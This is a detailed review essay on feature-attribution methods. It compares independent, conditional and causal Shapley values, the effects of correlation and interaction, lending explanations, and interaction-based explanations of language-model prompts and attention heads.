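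Conditional outputs are also hard to estimate. The obvious method averages the model's output over the rows that match the known values. But continuous measurements rarely match exactly, and if every value in a row is unique, any one of them matches only that row. Sundararajan and Najmi show that all the features then get equal credit, whatever the model does. Counting nearby values as matches avoids this, but they found no clear rule for how close the values should be.

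### Two models that make the same decisions

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, defended conditional replacement as more accurate. If an analyst knows only some of a person's features, the guess at the model's prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the model's average prediction given those features. Independent replacement gives a worse guess when the features are correlated.

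They tried their method on a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features, which they sorted into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk the most under their method lowered it the most under ordinary SHAP. The correct values are unknown, so the example shows how much the choice of method can matter but not which result is right.

An appendix to the same paper says that giving a non-zero value to a feature with no influence on the prediction would be "very odd". Conditional replacement does this to x2, unless "influence" includes what a feature reveals about other features.

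Both sides ran simulations, but each used its own definition of the right answer, so the results can't show which definition to use. Aas and colleagues measured the distance from the exact conditional values. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the correct value to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is what independent replacement gives for a linear model.

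Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, made the stronger argument that a model's behaviour at impossible inputs explains none of its real decisions. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every row, so that the models f = x1 and g = x2 make the same decision for everyone. Independent replacement gives all the credit to x1 in f and to x2 in g, while conditional replacement gives each feature half in both. Someone who wants to know why the models decide as they do has no reason to expect different answers for f and g, but an engineer who wants to know what happens if x2 is entered wrongly does have a reason.

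Frye and colleagues tested this on a neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but the importance of sex fell to zero under independent replacement. Under conditional replacement, the two networks' explanations stayed similar.

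They also built a test in which they knew what made each outlier unusual. The data had 10,000 rows with 20 features each. In 99% of the rows, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were close to 0 and the remaining fifteen close to 1, or the reverse. A model detected these outliers perfectly, so a good explanation should rank the first five features highest. Independent replacement failed to rank them highest for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors.

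The failures occurred because replacing some features at random mixes zeros with ones, which creates new outliers. This is better evidence than the tests on linear models, since the simulation determines which features are out of place. But Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the features, which gave conditional replacement an advantage it lacks on real data, where the distribution has to be estimated.

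### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Lundberg and colleagues proposed that the choice between independent and conditional replacement should depend on the purpose. They call independent replacement "true to the model" because it credits only features the model uses, and conditional replacement "true to the data" because it shares credit among features that carry the same information.

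Their example of the first purpose is a bank that refuses a loan. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set the features to their average values one after another, up to ten of them, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the ranking from independent replacement.

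This result was nearly inevitable because the model is linear in log-odds, so a feature's value under independent replacement is exactly the change from setting it to its average. Still, the test shows that the conditional ranking would have directed applicants to features that have little or no effect on the model's output.

For the opposite purpose, they used measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response equal to the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to pick one feature from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by independent values. A biologist choosing genes to study would rather see the whole correlated group than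 the one gene the lasso happened to keep.

But the biologist could also change the model. Chen and colleagues trained an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and explained it with independent replacement. This worked about as well as explaining the lasso with conditional values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

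### Three questions

This reply works best when the question is whether the model uses a feature. With independent replacement, a non-zero value shows that the output depends on the feature for at least some inputs, but a conditional value, such as the 0.45 for x2, does not show this. A zero for one prediction is weaker evidence, because a linear model gives zero to any feature that equals its average, so the analyst has to check many predictions. If the output depends on the feature only at combinations of values that never occur, the feature is in the model's formula but does not affect any real decision.

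An applicant who asks what to change needs to know how the features affect one another. Suppose a lender's score is f = x1, where x1 is income. Working more hours may raise the applicant's income and so the score, but moving to a larger flat won't. Whether x2 is hours worked or flat size, independent replacement gives it a value of 0 and conditional replacement gives it 0.45, because neither method accounts for cause and effect.

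Conditional replacement is better suited to learning about the world from the data, provided that the model is accurate. Frye and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted probabilities are exactly right, the conditional values show how well each feature predicts the outcome. They checked this on survey data, using whether people had taken each of ten other drugs to predict whether they had taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and averaged how much each feature improved the accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional values from a single forest. But a feature can predict an outcome without causing it, so a high value for a gene is a reason to test its effect by experiment.

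### Adding what causes what

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, agree with Janzing and colleagues that the analyst should set features rather than observe them. But they apply the change to the real-world feature instead of the model's input field. When the analyst sets x2, any inputs that x2 affects also change, taking the values they would have if someone had changed x2 in the world.

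*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) takes a different route. It averages only over the orders in which known causes come before their effects, so a root cause gets the credit for everything that follows from it. Heskes and colleagues show that an analyst can combine this with their own method. For f = x1 with both features equal to 1, as before, their formulas give:

| Reason for the correlation | Causal values of x1 and x2 | Causal values with causes first |
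|---|---|---|
| x2 causes x1 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| x1 causes x2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Something else causes both | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.45 |

The data are the same in all four rows, so analyzing their correlations cannot show which row applies. If x2 is hours worked, the top row applies and x2 gets credit, but if x2 is the size of the flat, income causes x2 and x2 gets none.

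Even so, the applicant shouldn't read 0.45 as the effect of changing x2. If x2 causes x1, raising x2 by 1 raises x1 by 0.9 on average, which raises the score by the same amount. The causal Shapley value is half of that because it averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. An applicant who knows how a change would affect the other features can enter all the new values into the model and get the new score directly.

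Heskes and colleagues also separate a feature's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through other features. All of the 0.45 is indirect, since the model does not use x2. Independent replacement includes only direct effects, so it misses root causes that affect the output solely through other features.

They illustrate this with a boosted-tree model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On both 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Independent replacement explained both predictions in much the same way, mostly by temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. The causal values also credited the season, so they differed between the two days. Putting causes first credited mostly the season.

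These methods are only as good as the causal assumptions behind them. The package described in *shapr* (2025) offers both, and the user has to supply at least a partial order of causes. For the causal values, the user must also state whether features of equal rank share a hidden cause.

Putting causes first can change Shapley values a lot, even when the supposed cause has no effect on the other feature. For example, when a model computes the exclusive-or of two independent fair coin flips and outputs 1, each coin has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first coin comes before the second, the first coin's value falls to 0 and the second's rises to 1/2. Causal values without this ordering stay at 1/4.

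*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) agrees with Janzing and colleagues. It argues that conditional averaging creates causal effects that don't exist, and concludes that nobody should use it with correlated features. The objection is right about anyone who reads the 0.45 as an effect, since that number would be the same if x1 caused x2. It doesn't apply to someone who only wants to know what x2 reveals about the output. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses the same f = x1 example and mainly chooses conditional values because they show what a feature reveals about the output.

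### Compromises and defaults

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a decomposition that combines the two versions, so that an explanation can cover both the model and the dependence between features.

*RelShap* (2026) covers cases where one feature determines another but not the other way round, as a postcode may determine a city. In its example, x1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8, and x2 is half of x1, rounded up. If x1 is known, the method fills in x2 exactly. If only x2 is known, it draws x1 independently. For the model x1 + x2 at x1 = 8 and x2 = 4, the output is 5 above average, and the methods divide it as follows:

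| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replacement | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| RelShap | 4.25 | 0.75 |
| Conditional replacement | 2.75 | 2.25 |

RelShap gives x1 half the credit that x2 would otherwise get, because knowing x1 reveals x2. It still has to query the model at some impossible pairs, such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 4.

In practice, analysts often use whichever method their software defaults to. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used tools, such as TreeSHAP, a fast version for tree-based models, default to independent replacement. The paper accepts that independent replacement answers a causal question about the model, but it develops statistical inference for the conditional version because existing packages offered no confidence intervals with established guarantees.

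Conditional replacement is harder to do well. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that any error in the estimated distribution carries over into the explanation. The paper's own method is for people who have a model's predictions but can't query the model, so they can't produce an explanation that is true to the model, only one based on the data.

People may also find independence easier to understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated a version that draws every missing feature separately as the clearest. That version breaks even the correlations among the missing features, so it produces more unrealistic rows than ordinary independent replacement. Its high clarity rating therefore doesn't show that its explanations are correct.

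### Proxies for a protected trait

The settlement fails when a question concerns both the model and the data, and discrimination is the most important example. A lender may leave a protected trait out of its model, but other features can serve as proxies that reveal it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a CV and a combination of features in a browsing history, either of which can reveal gender. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) adds ZIP codes, surnames and occupations.

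Suppose the lender's score is f = x1, where x1 is the length of an applicant's credit history and x2 is age. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, the scores follow age closely. A regulator examining this particular model would choose to be true to the model, and independent replacement would give age a value of 0. That value is correct because the model never reads age, but it could reassure the regulator about a model that scores younger people lower. Similarly, in the census experiment, the importance of sex fell to zero while nearly all the predictions stayed the same.

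Conditional replacement gives age a value of 0.45, and Chen and colleagues suggest using this method to detect this kind of hidden dependence. But Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a non-zero value can lead people to believe a model reads a feature when it doesn't. The value also can't show whether the lender has a good reason to use credit history. And because the method divides attribution among correlated features, adding more proxies to the explanation can shrink the protected trait's share without changing any decisions.

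Causal values don't settle this either. They would give age 0.45, because age affects the length of a credit history. But if a trait and its proxy were correlated only because they shared a cause, the trait would get 0, even if scores differed just as much between groups.

Comparing the model's scores across groups answers the question about outcomes more directly, and testing how well the inputs predict the trait can find the proxies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can find them too. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* proposes a single criterion for finding proxies that works for different types of feature and for rare groups. It also distinguishes single-feature proxies from sets of features that reveal the trait only in combination. An analyst who checks one feature at a time would miss these sets.

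## How much the two problems matter in real models

Small examples such as the loan score show that interactions and correlation can each make a chart misleading, but not which problem is worse in practice. To find out, researchers need cases where they know the correct importance scores, or models whose interactions they can measure.

### A direct comparison on four features

Smith, Acquesta and colleagues, in *Assessing the Fidelity of Explanations with Global Sensitivity Analysis*, compared the two problems directly. The researchers, mostly at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, used two formulas with four features:

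- additive: y = 2·x1 + 3·x2 + x3 + x4
- with an interaction: y = 2·x1 + 3·x2 + x3·x4

All four features were normally distributed around zero, with the least spread in x1 and the most in x4. In one version of the data they were independent, and in the other x1 and x2 were perfectly correlated, which the researchers chose as the worst case. For each of the four combinations of formula and data, they generated 1,000 rows and trained a random forest. They then compared the scores from several explanation methods with exact Shapley values calculated from the formula. With both sets of scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the fidelity of a feature's score is:

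fidelity = 1 − |exact score − estimated score|

The methods came closest to the exact values when the features were independent and the formula was additive. Correlation reduced their accuracy, and the interaction reduced it much more. A version of SHAP designed for correlated features did worse than ordinary SHAP when the formula contained the interaction. Permutation importance and the forest's own scores, which measure how much its splits on each feature help, held up best. Permutation importance counts every interaction in full for each feature involved, which makes its result less surprising.

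This ranking of the two problems depends heavily on the formulas. Because x3 and x4 average zero, the product x3·x4 also averages zero at every fixed value of either feature, so their partial dependence curves are flat, as in exclusive-or. The product is also a large part of the model, so it did more harm than a weaker interaction would have. If the spreads of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are variances, the product accounts for 12 of the 34 units of output variance, or 35%. If they are standard deviations, it accounts for 78%.

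The correlated features appear only in linear terms, where correlation does the least harm. The study never correlates x3 with x4, so it doesn't test features that are both correlated and interacting. The regression of Boston house prices that Borgonovo and colleagues studied had both problems, and ordinary permutation vastly exaggerated the importance of one feature.

The test also compares explanations of the forest with the formula that generated the data. If the forest learned the product poorly from 1,000 rows, even a perfect explanation of the forest would be less faithful to the formula. The study is good evidence that ignoring interactions can be worse than ignoring correlation, but it can't show that it usually is.

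Measuring the effects of feature interactions and correlations on the same real datasets would be more informative. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* gives a way to separate the two effects and proves that its decomposition is unique.

### A simulated steel furnace

*Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling* (Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues, 2024) uses a more realistic system, a chemical simulation of an electric arc furnace, which melts steel with an electric current. The researchers varied inputs such as arc power and the rates of oxygen and carbon injection, and recorded the share of carbon in the finished steel. The simulation ran for about a week and produced roughly 10,000 usable samples. Because the researchers had the simulator's code, they could calculate the true slope of the output with respect to each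 input.

They trained models on 90% of the data, explained the predictions for the remaining 10%, and repeated this 50 times. They also added increasing amounts of noise to the training data. The explanation methods were the model's plain gradient, a gradient averaged over ten neighbouring samples, a local version of accumulated local effects, LIME and SHAP.

The first three methods, which measure how the output responds to a change, recovered the true sensitivities well when the model was accurate, but LIME and SHAP did not, even without noise. Averaging over neighbours often helped, particularly with boosted trees, because the slope of a fitted model at a single point can be erratic. A slope is a one-at-a-time change with a very small step, so one-at-a-time analysis did well here despite the complex interactions in the process. The researchers wanted to know how the output responds locally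 to each input, which is what a slope measures.

However, the scoring method exaggerates SHAP's failure. Kantz and colleagues multiply every explanation by the feature's value, rescale the results for each sample so the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1, and compare them with the true slopes treated the same way. Multiplying by the feature's value makes sense for slopes, but a SHAP value already includes the feature's distance from its average.

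In the linear model f = x1 + x2, where both features average zero, the true slopes are both 1. At x1 = −3 and x2 = 1, multiplying the slopes by the features gives −3 and 1, which become 0 and 1 after rescaling. The exact SHAP values are also −3 and 1, but multiplying them by the features gives 9 and 1, which become 1 and 0. A correct SHAP explanation therefore gets the worst possible score. Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their score partly favours methods that measure effects.

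Low scores are also hard to interpret. Explanations scored about 0.55 when the researchers replaced the inputs with random noise, but slope-based explanations of a group of neural networks trained on such noise still scored about 0.75. The study's firmest result is that an explanation can describe the real process only as well as the model does.

### How much interaction tabular data need

Another way to measure how much interactions matter is to compare the accuracy of an additive model with that of an unrestricted one. If the additive model predicts as well, there is little reason to include interactions, and one-at-a-time analysis of the additive model is exact. If it predicts less well, but adding interactions between pairs of features makes up the difference, most of the useful interactions involve only two features.

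An explainable boosting machine is a model built for this middle position. It has the form:

f(x) = c + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum has one curve per feature, and the second covers a limited number of pairs. Training builds the curves from many small trees, cycling through the features one at a time. It then adds the pairs that explain the most remaining error. A reader can plot every curve as a line and every pair as a heat map, and together these plots show the whole model. For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum gives the log-odds.

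In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues tested an early version of this approach by predicting which pneumonia patients would die and which hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't.

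| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Interactions contributed little to accuracy on either problem. Allowing curves instead of straight lines improved the AUC by 0.011 on one and 0.027 on the other, while adding pairwise interactions improved it by only another 0.003 or 0.004. The unrestricted models did no better than the model with pairwise interactions, except on readmissions, where the difference was 0.001.

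Despite these results, the random forest may have contained many interactions, because a forest can use them even when an additive model would predict equally well. A one-at-a-time chart of the forest would miss them. A small average gain can also hide a large effect on a few patients. And the results apply only to features that mean something on their own, such as age or blood pressure. A single pixel or letter usually doesn't, so an additive model of pixels would recognise dogs poorly.

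#### Building a readable model instead

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes from results like these that people should stop explaining opaque models when the stakes are high. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader doesn't know which. She also argues that for data with meaningful features, opaque models are often no more accurate than readable ones. One of her examples is a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal record, which predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts have used.

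In the pneumonia data, a readable model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them more intensively. Doctors could see the asthma term and remove it. A one-at-a-time query of an opaque model could have revealed the same pattern, but correcting it would have been harder without a separate term to edit.

The argument about wrong explanations applies best to methods that replace the model with an approximation, as LIME does. A one-at-a-time bar instead shows the difference between two of the model's actual outputs, so it can be incomplete without being false. Smith and colleagues accept that useful explanations trade completeness against fidelity, since a complete and faithful one would be the model itself.

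Another reply is that the person who needs an explanation often didn't choose the model. An applicant or outside auditor may only be able to submit queries. Readable models are also much harder to build for images and text, although Rudin has worked on image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with training examples.

Readable models don't solve the problem of correlated features either. If a model has one curve for income on a tax return and another for income on payslips, training can split the effect of income between them in many ways, and each curve may look unimportant. A reader can see exactly what the model computes and still misjudge how much income matters.

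### Reasons for refusing a loan

US lenders have used a form of one-at-a-time comparison for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle refused applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. The official commentary to Regulation B has long described two acceptable ways to choose those reasons from a credit score, though it doesn't require either. Both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

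Suppose a scorecard adds up points for three factors, and an applicant gets 40, 55 and 35:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, barely approved | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Debt | 55 | 60 | 5 | 58 | 3 |
| Income | 35 | 50 | 15 | 52 | 17 |

Each shortfall is the number of points the applicant would gain by moving to the average on that factor alone. A scorecard is additive, so the shortfalls add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's total and the average total. The comparison group is the baseline, and changing it here changes the main reason from payment history to income.

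When factors interact, they no longer have separate scores to compare. In the loan example, an applicant with high debt and unstable income but no missed payment scores 5 (higher is riskier). If each problem occurs independently in half of all applicants, replacing this applicant's debt with that of a random applicant lowers the score by 2.5 on average. Replacing the income status lowers it by 2. Replacing both lowers it by 3.5, less than the sum of 4.5, because the two single changes partly remove the same interaction. The commentary also accepts methods whose results are substantially similar to those of its two examples, but it doesn't say how to divide an interaction between factors.

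Correlation creates a different problem. The reasons must describe factors that the lender considered or scored, so the lender can't name a feature only because it correlates with one the model uses. This favours explanations that are true to the model. But the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. If a lender splits debt into eight overlapping measures, each may have a small shortfall and be left off the list, even if debt as a whole was the main reason.

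Software companies sell tools that choose such reasons for complex models. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit that studies financial technology, to test products from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools. The researchers built a range of lending models and assessed whether the tools gave lenders the information they need to explain refusals, check for discrimination and manage the risks of using a model. They did this partly by checking whether different tools gave consistent results for the same question about the same model.

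When tools disagree, the stated reason may depend on which product the lender bought. This doesn't prove that a tool is wrong, because tools can use different baselines or treat correlated features differently. Several tools could also agree on a misleading answer if they all replace features independently and so query the model at the same kind of unrealistic applicant. When features are correlated, a test also has to specify whether the reason should be one the model uses or one that reflects how applicants' circumstances change together.

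### Interactions among the parts of a prompt

Language depends on combinations of words, so interactions seem likely to matter more in a language model than in a credit score. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" sound negative, but together they are favourable. Until recently, researchers could measure interactions properly only for inputs with up to about 20 parts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extended this to about 1,000.

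They mask random selections of words or sentences, about half of them on average, and record how the output changes. For a question, the output is the log-probability of the model's original answer. They then write the output as a sum of terms, one for each influential set of words. A term changes sign whenever one more or one fewer word in its set is masked.

If the three loan features were coin flips, this method would give terms of size 1 for a missed payment, 1.5 for debt, 1 for unstable income, and 1 for the interaction between debt and unstable income. The squares of these terms are the variances in the Sobol' table, so an explanation with only single-feature terms would leave out the 19% of the variance that comes from the interaction.

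A 1,000-word prompt contains far too many sets of words to test individually. SPEX masks combinations of words chosen so that the pattern of changes in the output identifies the words in an influential set. It borrows this technique from digital communication, where error-correcting codes let a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. The method works only if a small number of sets account for most of the effect.

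They tested the method on film reviews, on HotpotQA's multi-document questions and on DROP, whose questions about a passage require operations such as counting and sorting. The table gives the share of the variance in the output that each explanation predicted for new random masks:

| Task | Length of text | Terms found by SPEX | Single-feature scores | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
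| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 114 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 59 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 57 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The best single-feature scores left 16% to 41% of the variance unexplained on film reviews and about half or more on most of the question tasks. Interactions probably account for most of this unexplained variance, since the researchers ran the model at least 16,000 times per text, enough to estimate the single-feature scores well. SPEX explained part of it with an average of 36 to 370 terms, including single-feature terms. It still left much unexplained on long texts, perhaps because the missing interactions were too numerous or too weak for it to find.

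SHAP values were the worst at predicting the outputs for masked texts, and often did worse than a constant guess. Kang and colleagues don't find this surprising, because Shapley values are designed to add up to the output for the full text, not to predict those outputs.

These percentages apply to texts with half their words missing. They don't measure the error in a leave-one-out score, which by definition gives the correct effect of removing one part from the full prompt. Models may also behave oddly on such text, so some of the measured interactions may come from extrapolation. The models were also small, with a DistilBERT classifier for the reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the questions.

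#### A trolley rolling the wrong way

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. They changed the trolley problem, an ethics puzzle, so that the runaway trolley was heading away from the five people on the track, and asked the model whether it was true that you should not pull the lever. It wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

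SHAP attributed the model's error to each of the two occurrences of "trolley" separately. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by rewriting the puzzle without those words.

One such test used the small Llama model, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. The analysis pointed to harmful words in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever may cause strain because you haven't stretched. That sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever, so it should help, but deleting it raised accuracy to 20.8%.

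#### Fewer runs

For 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to explain one output. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this by about a factor of ten in *ProxySPEX*. They found that when a set of words had a large term, the sets formed by leaving out one word usually did too. This held more than 80% of the time in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. Boosted trees learn such patterns well, so the researchers train them to predict the language model's output from the mask, then extract the interactions from the trees.

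About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one weight per feature, the kind ContextCite uses. As the number of runs grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after the linear model had stopped. Removing the features ProxySPEX selected also changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by single-feature scores.

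Part of the nested pattern comes from the way SPEX represents interactions, so the pattern doesn't establish that single-feature scores rarely miss an interaction completely. If a model adds 1 only when three words are all present, SPEX's sum contains a term of equal size for each of the seven non-empty sets of those words. A leave-one-out analysis that starts from a prompt with none of the three words would still find no effect. Butler and colleagues also show that their method does poorly on artificial functions that have large interactions without smaller ones among the same features.

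#### How many interactions there are

Other researchers count interactions differently, treating each one as a term that applies only when all the words in a set are present. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, give the example of "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. They found that the largest 3% to 5% of the interactions nearly reproduced a model's output for every possible masking of a multiple-choice question. One of their questions has 13 words to mask and, by their count, 16,384 possible interactions, so 3% to 5% is still about 490 to 820 interactions.

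*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found, using 20 samples, that a few interactions dominate in several small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Because these studies agree, a short list of terms can probably describe most of what a small model does with a short text. The length of the list depends on how the researchers define a term.

Trivial changes to the prompt alter many of the interactions. In Qin and colleagues' main example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the instructions switched the model's answer from right to wrong. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When such a change altered the answer, about half the large interactions reversed sign, and fewer than 7% kept both the same sign and roughly the same size. Most of the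 large interactions changed substantially even when the answer stayed the same.

Interactions among many words were the least stable, perhaps partly because of how they are calculated. Calculating an interaction among four words means combining 16 outputs, adding some and subtracting others. If each output varies independently by a small amount, the result varies four times as much, and with ten words it varies 32 times as much. Kang and colleagues avoid this type of term because it can amplify small fluctuations.

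*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) compared models and found that the interactions they share tend to involve fewer words than those they don't. Pairs and other small groups of words are therefore a better basis for conclusions meant to apply to more than one prompt or model.

It is less clear that people benefit from seeing the interactions. In HotpotQA, people labeled the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX's top interactions matched these labels better than those of competing methods. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the labels only list the sentences and don't show how they combine, so they can't confirm that SPEX combined them correctly. It also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to read than single-feature scores.

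### Switching off one component at a time

Researchers also change the internal parts of a language model one at a time, switching off a layer or an attention head (a unit that moves information between words) to see what it does. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Tom McGrath and colleagues found that when they switched off one attention layer, a later layer often compensated for part of the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found similar compensation for single attention heads across several model families and sizes, though it was incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt. The drop in performance after removing one component therefore understates what the component was contributing. This is the redundancy problem, except that the backup may become active only after the removal.

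Removing many components at once can reveal some of these dependencies. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three layers (96 heads) at a time. For each of 5,000 random selections of heads, they switched those heads off and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. They used the results to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced models on the other 111 questions.

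Models reduced in this way were more accurate than those chosen with a linear model that gives each head one score, and more accurate than the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the effect in the last three layers than in the first three, mostly because of interactions between heads in the same layer. Individual head scores are therefore likely to be least reliable near the end of the network, at least for this model and this kind of question.
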